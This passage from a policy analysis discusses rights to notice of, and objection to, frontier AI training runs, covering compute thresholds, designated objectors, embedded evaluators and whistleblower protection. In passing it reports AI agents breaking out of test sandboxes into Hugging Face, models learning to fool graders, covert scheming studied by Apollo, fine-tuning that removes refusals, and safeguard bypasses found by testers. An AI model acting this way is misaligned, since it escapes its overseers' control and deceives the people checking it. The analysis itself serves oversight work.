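The computing power used in reinforcement learning is harder to measure than that used in pre-training, because the model writes many attempts and the developer may discard most of them before adjusting the parameters. Suppose the model from the example generates 10 trillion tokens and trains on 2 trillion of them. The formula gives 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP for the tokens used in training, but generating the attempts takes another 4 × 10^25, so the formula misses more than 60% of the total. The guidelines require a developer to count the computing power used to generate private data, including data it throws away, which presumably covers these attempts. But the developer can leave out computing power used only to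 evaluate the model, such as that used in the tests in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

A developer could also try to stay below a threshold by splitting a run into parts. To prevent the simplest ways of doing this, the European Commission adds up all the training of one model, including the training of any separate models whose parameters are merged to make it. But it excludes the training of a "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation. A small model could therefore gain much of a large model's ability while most of the computing power behind it went uncounted.

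A developer could also fail to report a run. *Certified Safe* says that a run this large would be difficult to hide because the spending is so visible. Belfield suggests that auditors send cryptographic puzzles to random chips in large data centres. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported run, though the test does not show the auditor what the chip is computing.

The most serious gap is fine-tuning. Suppose someone fine-tunes the model from the example on a billion tokens about breaking into computer systems. This takes 6 × (2 × 10^12) × 10^9 = 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1/50,000 of the original run's compute. The 100,000 chips would finish in five minutes, and 1,000 chips would need a little over eight hours. Fine-tuning on that scale would fall below any threshold meant for frontier pre-training, but it can sharpen a specialised skill or train away a model's refusal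 to help with dangerous requests.

The EU has a separate rule for companies that modify someone else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a company becomes the provider of the modified model, with a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original was a model with systemic risk, the company must then also notify the Commission. In the example, the threshold would be 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is enough to train the model on about 17 trillion tokens, nearly 17,000 times as many as the billion-token modification uses.

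If the original model has systemic risk, a company that does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it uses a third of 10^25 FLOP instead. In this case that limit is 60 times lower, so a company that knows less about the model it is modifying faces a stricter rule. The billion-token modification would still be far below the lower limit.

The European Commission deliberately set a high limit. It expects a modification of that size to change the model's risks in ways the original developer could not foresee, and it acknowledges that few modifications reach the limit today. Its FAQ presents this as an advantage because most companies can adapt models without taking on a provider's duties. That is reasonable for a rule about paperwork, since registering every fine-tuned customer-service model would make the few important entries hard to find. But the amount of computing power used indicates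 only roughly how much training a model received, and nothing about what it was trained on.

### Triggers other than size

A rule could instead require notice for models with dangerous capabilities. Belfield accepts that this would be more direct, but points out that developers often discover such capabilities only after training, too late for advance notice. The rule could use predicted capabilities, like those in the *Certified Safe* application, but the developer makes the prediction and would have an interest in keeping it low.

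Another option is to go by the size of the developer. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would set duties that vary with developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) says size would be measured by the company's revenue and resources. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported instead that the duties would depend on what a system can do, and that the sponsor hoped for a committee hearing in November. The three reports mention published information about models, plans for managing risk, outside audits and incident reports, but no notice of planned runs.

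A rule based on the developer's size has an advantage for notice, because everyone knows which companies are large before a run begins. If it covered everything those companies train, it could include research models and fine-tuning that a FLOP threshold misses. It would not cover a small firm that downloads a powerful model and retrains it for hacking.

A rule could also depend on what the developer plans to have the model do. It might require notice, regardless of the run's size, before anyone trains a frontier model to attack computer systems or tests it with the usual safeguards off. Developers know in advance when they plan to do these things, and such a rule would have suited the OpenAI case better than any FLOP threshold. It would be harder to write, because training a model to find flaws in software also helps people repair them. The most workable arrangement may be a size threshold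 for pre-training and a list of hazardous activities for everything after it.

### What a public notice would give away

Developers have good reasons not to publish a full notice. A rival that knew the example's size and the number of chips could work out that pre-training would take 174 days, and so roughly when to expect the product. The balance between parameters and tokens is also valuable, because companies spend heavily on experiments to find it. Thieves could learn from the notice which data centre holds the model and when it will be worth stealing. The safety section is risky too, because a statement that nobody monitors the tests would help intruders as well as objectors.

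A company can reasonably keep its methods secret, but it has a weaker case for hiding a planned run. Frontier training depends on what Belfield calls "huge, visible, expensive infrastructure", and competitors watch one another closely.

Outsiders could learn of each planned run from a short public entry in an otherwise confidential register. The developer would give the regulator the full notice and mark the parts it considered proprietary, as *Certified Safe* proposes for its application. The regulator would then decide what to withhold, because a developer allowed to decide could withhold everything. Outsiders would have to rely on separate access rules to see the confidential parts.

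For the illustrative run, the public entry might name the developer and describe the run as pre-training of a new general-purpose model above 10^26 FLOP. It would give the month training could start and the last day for objections, but not the exact size, the architecture or the location. It could also state whether automated monitoring will cover the training, the tests and any internal deployment. That statement would have been enough for the university researcher to see the gap in monitoring without learning anything about the model's design. An intruder could see the gap too, but a developer that had to publish this information would have a reason to extend the monitoring before filing.

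## Who would hold the right to object

Knowing about a planned run does not entitle anyone to contest it. If anyone has standing to object, rivals and cranks can object too. If only a few chosen people have it, whoever chooses them can pick people who will rarely object. The table compares five possible holders of the right, based on the closest existing roles.

| Holder | Who appoints and dismisses | Who pays | Expertise | How others could capture the holder | How the holder could abuse the right |
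|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any member of the public | Nobody | The objector | Varies widely | Hard to capture as a group, though a rival can pay individuals | Mass or repeated filings |
| Accredited researcher | A regulator | A university or grants | Deep, often in one subject | Through grants, or a hope of future employment | Objecting for publicity or to help a rival |
| Designated organisation | A minister designates it, and its own board hires staff | Donors, members or the state | Law and public policy, with technical help | Through a few large donors | Using objections as a campaign tool |
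| Statutory expert panel | A government | The same government | Broad, but part-time | Through appointments and control of information | Objecting, or staying silent, for political reasons |
| Embedded evaluator | The developer, unless a contract or law provides otherwise | The developer or a shared fund | The closest knowledge of the run | Through daily dependence on the developer | Using the threat of an objection in a private dispute |

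The best argument for letting anyone object is that useful evidence can come from people no regulator would think to accredit. The engineers who noticed the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, might not have counted as safety researchers. But a regulator would have to read at least part of every objection before rejecting it, and an AI model can now write a plausible one in seconds. A filing fee would deter students more than rival developers. It would probably be more practical to let anyone send comments but give only a smaller group the right to an individual answer.

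### Designated organisations and the UK super-complaint

For more than twenty years, UK consumer groups have had a right to an answer when they make a super-complaint, a formal complaint that some feature of a market is significantly harming consumers. Under section 11 of the Enterprise Act 2002, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) must publish a response within 90 days, stating what action, if any, it will take and giving its reasons. Some regulators of single industries have the same deadline. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, does not have to give reasons when it closes a qualified alert.

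Only bodies designated by a government minister can use the procedure, and Parliament can reject the order designating them. Under the official guidance, *Super-complaints*, an applicant must represent consumers, be likely to act independently, and show that it can argue a reasoned case, if necessary with outside advisers. It normally provides at least two years' accounts, the sources and extent of its funding, and a list of its directors' shareholdings and other directorships. The government publishes each application online for 12 weeks, and anyone can point out errors or omissions.

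Under the guidance, a body may own a business but can't complain about a market in which that business has an interest. It should not complain solely for publicity. The minister will withdraw designation from a body that makes frivolous complaints or uses complaints for competitive advantage. A body keeps its designation even if it never complains, so it has no reason to file a weak complaint to stay on the list.

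These bodies have rarely used the right. Insurance Post's *The dual pricing super complaint* lists 17 complaints from 2001 to 2018. The procedure took effect on 20 June 2003, according to Out-Law's *Protecting consumers with super-complaints* (2003), so at most 15 used it, or about one a year. A regulator could easily handle objections to training runs at that rate.

The outcomes of super-complaints vary widely. *What are super-complaints?* (2015), another government guide, lists possibilities from enforcement action to a finding that the complaint is unfounded. The best-known success began in 2005, when the charity Citizens Advice complained about payment protection insurance, which banks had mis-sold to borrowers. Insurance Post reported that customers had been reimbursed £32.2 billion by July 2018, but Lloyds Bank's record fine of £117 million came ten years after the complaint. The regulator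 took no action on a 2009 complaint about beer from the Campaign for Real Ale, a drinkers' group. A 2010 complaint about card surcharges led to new rules, but James Daley, who brought it for the consumer group Which?, said that companies exploited the rules' loose wording and that nobody enforced them.

Regulators seem to meet the deadline. Citizens Advice complained on 28 September 2018 that companies charged loyal customers more than new ones, and the CMA responded 82 days later, according to the CMA's *‘Loyalty penalty’ super-complaint* (2018). The response, *Loyalty Penalty*, put the cost at around £4 billion a year and recommended reforms. Two years later, Citizens Advice's *The loyalty penalty in essential markets* acknowledged progress but still asked regulators to turn proposals into action. In 2025 Which? complained to the Financial Conduct Authority about home and travel insurance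 and received a response 86 days later, based on the dates in HFW's *FCA response to Which? super-complaint*. The authority denied that it had done too little but expanded its review of how insurers handle claims, according to Which?.

The super-complaint process is too slow to copy exactly. In the illustrative timetable for a training run, the period for objections ends 60 days before the start. If an objector filed on the last day and the regulator took 90 days to answer, the answer would come 30 days into the run, after the run had passed 10^26 FLOP. The regulator could have a shorter deadline for objections to training, because a question about one run's monitoring is much narrower than a question about five consumer markets. But the objecting organisation would also have less time to prepare, since the example allows 30 days from notice to objection, while consumer groups can spend months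 on research before they file.

Accepting industry money need not disqualify a group. The UK government's criteria for super-complaints about online safety require a body to have relevant expertise and be independent of the regulated companies. With suitable safeguards, the body may still take money from those companies or include their representatives in its governance, according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 9th June 2025* (2025). Similar flexibility would help AI safety groups that accept computing credits from developers, although an objector to a training run should probably not have the developer's staff on its board.

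### Researchers accredited one at a time

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 gives vetted individual researchers a right to obtain internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The national regulator in the country where the platform is based decides who qualifies.

Applicants must belong to a research organisation, which can be a civil society group that does scientific research for the public interest. They must be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the research. They must be able to keep the data secure, and they must show that they need it to study systemic risks in the EU or what platforms do about those risks. They must also commit to publishing the results free of charge. The regulator can end a researcher's access if an investigation finds that they no longer meet the conditions.

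These are sensible criteria for an objector too, except perhaps the promise to publish, which could conflict with a developer's need to keep its security arrangements secret. The harder problem is that vetting covers only one research project. If researchers had to reapply for every training run, many would still be waiting when the objection period ended. A regulator could instead accredit them for several years and check only for new conflicts of interest when they filed an objection.

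Researchers also could not request internal data under Article 40 until the Commission's detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025, almost three years after the Act entered into force. They could request public data earlier, by applying to the platforms themselves. In October 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made this process too burdensome. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. These disputes suggest that developers should not decide who is qualified to object to their plans.

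Under Article 40, a vetted researcher may find that a platform's safeguards are inadequate and publish the finding, but the platform does not have to respond. A right to object would have to pair accreditation with a duty to respond.

### Independence for panels and embedded evaluators

A statutory panel and a team of embedded evaluators can both have the technical expertise that a consumer group lacks. But the panel depends heavily on the government that appoints it, as the EU's panel depends on the Commission, and the evaluators depend heavily on the developer that gives them access.

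Rosenbacke and colleagues judge independence by a standard that NASA applies to software that could endanger astronauts. It requires a separate team to check the software (technical independence), under separate managers (managerial independence) and with a separate budget (financial independence). METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident would only partly meet this standard, since OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered and supplied computing credits.

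Embedded evaluators would be less likely to pass the test if a developer hired them directly, because the developer could end their contract after an unwelcome objection. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose paying them from a pooled fund that all participating developers contribute to and an independent body administers. The person with authority to stop a run would not report to the developer's chief executive, so the developer could not dismiss that person.

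The same proposal includes safeguards for the independent body. Its five to seven members would serve fixed three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one of them. Developers and large investors would fund it through a levy, with no single contributor providing more than 20% of the money. The body would have to secure two years of funding before it published its first judgement. Three of the four people behind the proposal work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they may have an interest in its adoption.

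A pooled fund stops any one developer from cutting off funding to evaluators who object to its plans. It offers less protection against interests that all developers share, such as keeping objections rare, and a developer could still withdraw from a voluntary scheme. A compulsory levy would prevent this withdrawal. Bank supervisors get their money from a levy or from the state, and they work inside banks without being on the banks' payroll.

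Secure funding and legal powers don't guarantee that anyone will object. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Swiss financial regulator's handling of Credit Suisse. The regulator raised concerns for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. A panel or evaluator could be just as reluctant. One remedy in the proposal is to make supervisors record their decisions not to act and have someone review those decisions.

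The AI Office is drafting a narrower version of the independence test. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models provides for outside evaluators, and in July 2026 the Office presented draft requirements for them to experts from 19 organisations. In October it published a report of the discussion, which the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* summarises. Under the draft, evaluators should know the field of risk they are assessing, be able to test models for it, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The Office plans to score them on qualifications and independence. Participants suggested changes to the scoring system and to the criteria for financial and managerial independence.

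The Office calls these its current views, and they may change. They apply to evaluators whom developers engage, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) excluded the scientific panel's own requirements from the workshop. A score would also help accredit objectors, since it could distinguish a researcher with no ties to the developer from one with a small, declared grant. A pass-or-fail test would force the regulator either to ignore the grant or to exclude the researcher.

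### The scientists' letter of October 2026

On 13 October 2026, scientists called for an international body to oversee how companies contain AI models that can hack into computer systems. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reported 463 signatories from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the author of a standard AI textbook. They recommended that companies keep such models air-gapped (cut off from outside networks) by default. The new body would set standards for giving models safer internet access. Companies would have to report containment failures to it, and the reports would eventually become public.

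The signatories argued that voluntary commitments were not enough, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. A month earlier, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had signed a White House accord on safety measures with no formal means of enforcement. But a few days before the letter, the Commission's Henna Virkkunen had said the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems.

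In *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, Nichols (2026) described the proposed body as a regulator. The recommendations would have it write standards and keep records, but do not mention a power to stop a training run or a way for outsiders to object to one. Such a body could still make objections easier to write, because a researcher could compare a developer's plan with an agreed containment standard and cite earlier failures from the register.

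Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. He does not seem to have given a reason, but twelve days before the letter he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the recent incidents were "totally preventable" and came from poor human oversight and system design. In his view, OpenAI's agents did what people had asked of them, and the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed".

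This argument counts against treating the incidents as early signs of human extinction, but not obviously against a right to object. The university researcher in the earlier example could object to a training run without disagreeing with LeCun about anything.

### Why researchers might be the wrong people

LeCun's comments about safety researchers are a more direct challenge to giving them a formal role. He told Forlini that many of them have "an agenda to push", and said he meant effective altruism, a philosophical movement whose members have long worried about the dangers of AI. If a regulator accredits people from a small community with similar beliefs, they may raise the same few risks and neglect others.

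Shared funders make this worse. LeCun pointed to Holden Karnofsky, a former OpenAI board member who co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a major funder of AI safety research. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Her brother, Dario Amodei, denies being an effective altruist. A developer facing an objection could reasonably ask whether the objector's main funder has ties to a competitor, though these connections do not show that any researcher's work is biased.

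Disclosure would let the regulator answer that question case by case. The regulator could also limit how much of an accredited organisation's income may come from one donor, as the proposal for an independent body does. Neither measure would change what researchers believe, so the regulator would need to accredit people from other fields too. Rosenbacke and colleagues would reserve one seat on their body for AI safety and others for public health or a similar field, investment, law or supervision, and an industry that uses AI. A shared outlook also matters less if researchers only file objections and somebody else decides them, because a biased objector could then waste time but could not stop a run on conviction alone.

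Rivals have a financial reason to interfere. The developer in the earlier example plans to use 100,000 chips. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, a 30-day hold would cost it $144 million if the chips stood idle, far more than a competitor would need to pay for a sympathetic study. The UK's rules against competitive use of super-complaints would deter an organisation that values its designation, but they would not apply to a rival that quietly passes accurate information to an honest researcher. The regulator should probably still consider an objection based on such information, because a gap in monitoring is equally dangerous regardless of who noticed it.

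A strict rule against company ties could leave too few people to do the work. The AI Office picked only 20 organisations for its workshop on evaluators. Others may be qualified, but many of the people who understand frontier training learned about it at a frontier developer. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that supervisors will often work for a developer before or after their time as supervisors. They propose fixed terms, declared interests and a waiting period between the two jobs. A waiting period works only if someone pays researchers well enough to stay out of industry. A levy could also fund this. For objections about network isolation or monitoring, the regulator could also accredit cybersecurity experts who have never trained a frontier model.

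The 463 signatures show that many scientists are willing to publicly support outside oversight. But signing a letter takes much less time than examining a training plan within 30 days, and some signatories may have company ties that would disqualify them.

Restricting the right to researchers would also exclude most of the people who could be harmed. The UK procedure is more open because a consumer group gets its right by representing people, though it must also show that it can argue a case. A group representing hospitals or the volunteers who maintain public software libraries could qualify in the same way and hire technical advisers.

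People without a designated group of their own would need someone to take up their case. The UK has had super-complaints about policing since November 2018. *Police super-complaints*, the government's guide to the system, says that individuals cannot bring them. But under the guide's list of designated bodies, those bodies should work with other organisations and, where appropriate, complain about matters those organisations raise. A similar rule for AI would let the university researcher, or a company harmed by an earlier test, take evidence to a designated group. The group could still refuse, so it would help to designate several with different members and funders.

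## What objectors could see, and how their sources are protected

A designated group could say little about a planned run from a short public notice alone. To argue that the run should not start as proposed, its advisers would need documents, most of which the developer keeps internal.

The advisers would start with the training plan, which sets out each stage of the run and the tools and network connections the model will have. The data and the reward design matter because a model that can get a high score by fooling the grader will learn to fool graders. Because the new model does not exist yet, the closest thing to evidence about it is the previous model's test results. Incident logs record what went wrong in earlier runs, including events that staff noticed but misread, such as the message board at OpenAI. The advisers would also want a description of the security measures, as well as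 the developer's own risk assessment, which might show that its staff had already raised the same concern.

Apollo Research's proposal for "training-run assessments" covers much of this list. Outside assessors would study saved copies of a model from different points in training, records of its attempts at tasks, the reward signals and the developer's response to warning signs. Apollo argues that tests of the finished model are not enough to detect scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers. These assessments cover training that has already happened, so an objector would have to apply the findings about one model to the plan for the next.

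The table shows roughly who could see each kind of document in late 2026, based mainly on the terms OpenAI and Anthropic had announced for outside evaluators.

| Document | Public | Shared with some evaluators under contract | Usually withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training plan | General safety frameworks | Code and technical documents for existing models | Plans for future runs |
| Data and reward design | Broad summaries of training data | Selected datasets and reward records | Most data, graders and methods |
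| Previous model's results | Test results for released models | Saved copies from training, some unreleased models | Many results for internal models |
| Incident logs | Incidents the company discloses | Monitoring records from selected runs | The full log |
| Security measures | General descriptions | Monitoring systems | Details an intruder could use |
| Risk assessment | Redacted reports | Some of the unpublished evidence | Redacted passages |

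The law gives officials more information than it gives the public. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state's public records law does not cover these reports. When California sued OpenAI in November, Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An outside researcher would probably have struggled to compile that list.

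### The promise of employee-like access

Before the autumn of 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models remotely. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June by sending it requests over the internet. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited written reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before METR could publish it.

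In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) voluntarily committed Anthropic to much wider access. Embedded evaluators would have continuing, employee-like access so they could check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. They would have desks, badges and company laptops, and Anthropic could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the idea good and made a voluntary promise that OpenAI would adopt it too, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported.

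More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations soon tried to define what such a promise should mean. Their open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asks that evaluators get the same access as senior employees carrying out comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff. It would allow redactions only temporarily and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security. It also asks companies not to retaliate against evaluators, for instance by suing them.

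*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still privately seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this was not accurate for all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it redacts confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

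Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, comes close to the original promise. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague, and that it may share architectural details after internal approval if the stakes justify it.

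METR can publish findings about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices without the company's consent. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute them without revealing the redacted information. Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

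### OpenAI's pilot and the dispute with Apollo

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The terms it published, which the newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes at length, give each a different task:

- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
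- METR looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and sets its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce spends six weeks reviewing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

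None of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which thezvi considers an embedded evaluator's main function. Amodei also listed this function first.

The evaluators have less access than employees. Apollo can discuss confidential matters only with staff OpenAI has authorised, although it can suggest others. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said that conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

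Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI can redact confidential information from them, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish material from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

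In early December, less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as one part of one model's training. That part was reinforcement learning, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch. Outside experts told TechCrunch that this restriction would keep Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's systems act as their developers intend. Nightingale's researchers predicted in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

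Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the company's planned initial access. Chen said the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run of this kind to date, the transcripts, the monitors and staff. He was also disappointed by what looked like an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open. Apollo can ask for more access. Infobae attributes this point to Chen, while N1's *AI istraživači tvrde da im OpenAI ograničava provjeru sigurnosti njegovih modela* attributes it to Meinke. Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused.

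Much of what the two men said is compatible, because OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run is still one part of one model's training. They disagree about whether access to that run is enough. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo had accepted in advance that its access would cover only agreed claims, models and periods. That supports OpenAI's position, but OpenAI had also promised in its announcement that the first stage would include access to selected models, both public and unreleased. One of the claims Apollo has to assess is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and records of a single training run could hardly settle that. Apollo therefore seems right that it needs more than one run, but the talks are continuing, so it is too early to conclude that OpenAI has broken the agreement.

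### What access does not include

The terms that Anthropic and OpenAI have announced don't let an evaluator stop or delay a run. An evaluator who finds a serious problem can tell the company and, subject to redactions, the public. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions. Government testers have had the same difficulty. The UK's AI Security Institute found a way around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. OpenAI reported a fix, but the institute could not properly test the final version before release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that testing is of limited use if the company doesn't have to listen.

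Embedded evaluators would be more useful to an outside objector if they were already in place when the developer gave notice of a run. In the illustrative timetable, a four-month assessment that began with the notice would end about a month after pre-training started. An evaluator who already knew the previous model could read the new plan within days. But the evaluators' contracts would have to let them help the objector. Anthropic's agreement keeps the METR team's work separate even from other METR researchers who work with the company, so the team could not simply brief a designated group, though it could publish a finding for the group to cite.

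On 27 November the European Commission's AI Office invited experts to submit proposals for an online workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027. It asks how long evaluators should stay, who should resolve disputes about scope, and on what grounds and for how long a company might delay publication. It gives "pre-notice about new training methods" as an example of suitable access, which would put evaluators much closer to the position of an objector. The call creates no duty to admit anyone.

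In the United States the commitments remain voluntary. September's White House accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The six companies that signed it have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Amodei goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which includes embedded evaluators among its principles for a future law.

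### Employees as sources, and the October dismissals

Even an objector with generous access has to know what to ask for. An employee can tell them that a document exists, that the developer changed a plan last week, or that colleagues objected and were overruled. The university researcher in the earlier example learned of the monitoring gap from someone inside the company, and would not otherwise have known which part of the plan to read.

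OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October 2026. The Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

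The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. In a letter, they said they feared that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety.

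Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the messages and the policies. A company can have good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, even by sharing them with an evaluator it trusts. Either way, staff now know that contact with an outside evaluator can end in dismissal, and many will avoid any conversation that the company has not clearly approved. OpenAI's pilot gives them a list of approved conversations, which makes the rules clearer but also lets the company choose who speaks.

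Balesni has since criticised the pilot. In the week of the dismissals, Balesni saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise, and said nobody had a good answer. Balesni is a former employee in a dispute with the company and so not a neutral witness, but the published terms do fall short of what Altman promised.

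### What the law protects

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* covers AI safety concerns and reporting outside the company, and it bans retaliation. But it is a company policy, and an employee who has lost their job needs a right that a court will enforce.

In California, SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports.

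Suppose the developer in the example has published a safety framework that promises to monitor dangerous tests, but its training plan leaves them unmonitored. SB 53 makes a developer liable for failing to follow its own framework, so a safety employee who reported the plan to the attorney general would have a good claim to protection. The employee would have a much weaker claim if they sent the plan to the university researcher, who is not on the Act's list of recipients. These provisions cover only employees, so an embedded evaluator appears to have no protection under them.

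EU law covers more people. Since August 2026 the AI Act has extended the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive protects contractors and former workers as well as employees, and an employer that punishes someone after a report has to prove that it had another reason. It also protects people who go public, but usually only if they first reported to the authorities and received no adequate response in time, or if the danger is imminent. But if the AI Act does not apply to a model still in development, an employee may have no breach to report before training. Staff in San Francisco may also find it hard to rely on rights that EU member states enforce.

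The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill some of these gaps. It would protect employees and contractors across the country who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, even if the developer has broken no law. Companies could not use employment contracts to waive the protection. The bill does not appear to have become law.

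All three sets of rules mainly protect reports to officials or within the company. None clearly protects an employee who gives an outside researcher the facts for an objection. British employment law lists "prescribed persons" to whom workers can report with strong protection, including a charity, the NSPCC, for concerns about child welfare. A law on training runs could list designated objectors in the same way, perhaps on condition that they keep trade secrets confidential.

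### Keeping secrets while sharing facts

A full training plan contains the commercial and security details that a public notice would have to leave out. Its supporting documents may also include test results that could help someone build a weapon, and those results need a different safeguard from trade secrets.

Trade secrets have caused most of the trouble with embedded evaluators. thezvi points out that even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide, which makes real access expensive and annoying. According to The Indian Express, the companies have discussed barring evaluators from working at two developers at once and having company employees watch them at work. The first measure is reasonable, though it would reduce an already small supply of experts. The second could ruin private interviews with staff, since few people will criticise their employer in front of a colleague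 sent to observe.

Courts and regulators have handled similar conflicts over access to confidential material for decades. In US software lawsuits, a judge can issue a protective order that lets one side's experts read the other side's source code on a computer with no network connection, and can punish experts who disclose it. In some competition cases, the European Commission lets a company's outside lawyers and economists study confidential data in a secure reading room, and officials check their report for secrets before it leaves the room.

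The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets people request sensitive documents before they file an objection. Under the standard order in its notices of reactor hearings, they have ten days to make the request. Staff then have ten days to decide whether the requester is likely to have standing and needs the documents. Successful requesters sign a non-disclosure undertaking and generally have at least 25 days after receiving the documents to file an objection based on them.

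These periods would nearly fit the illustrative timetable for a training run. If the developer gave notice on day −90, the researcher would have to request documents by day −80 and would have an answer by day −70. If the documents arrived three days later, the objection would be due on day −42, 18 days after the ordinary deadline. The regulator would still have four weeks to decide before day −14.

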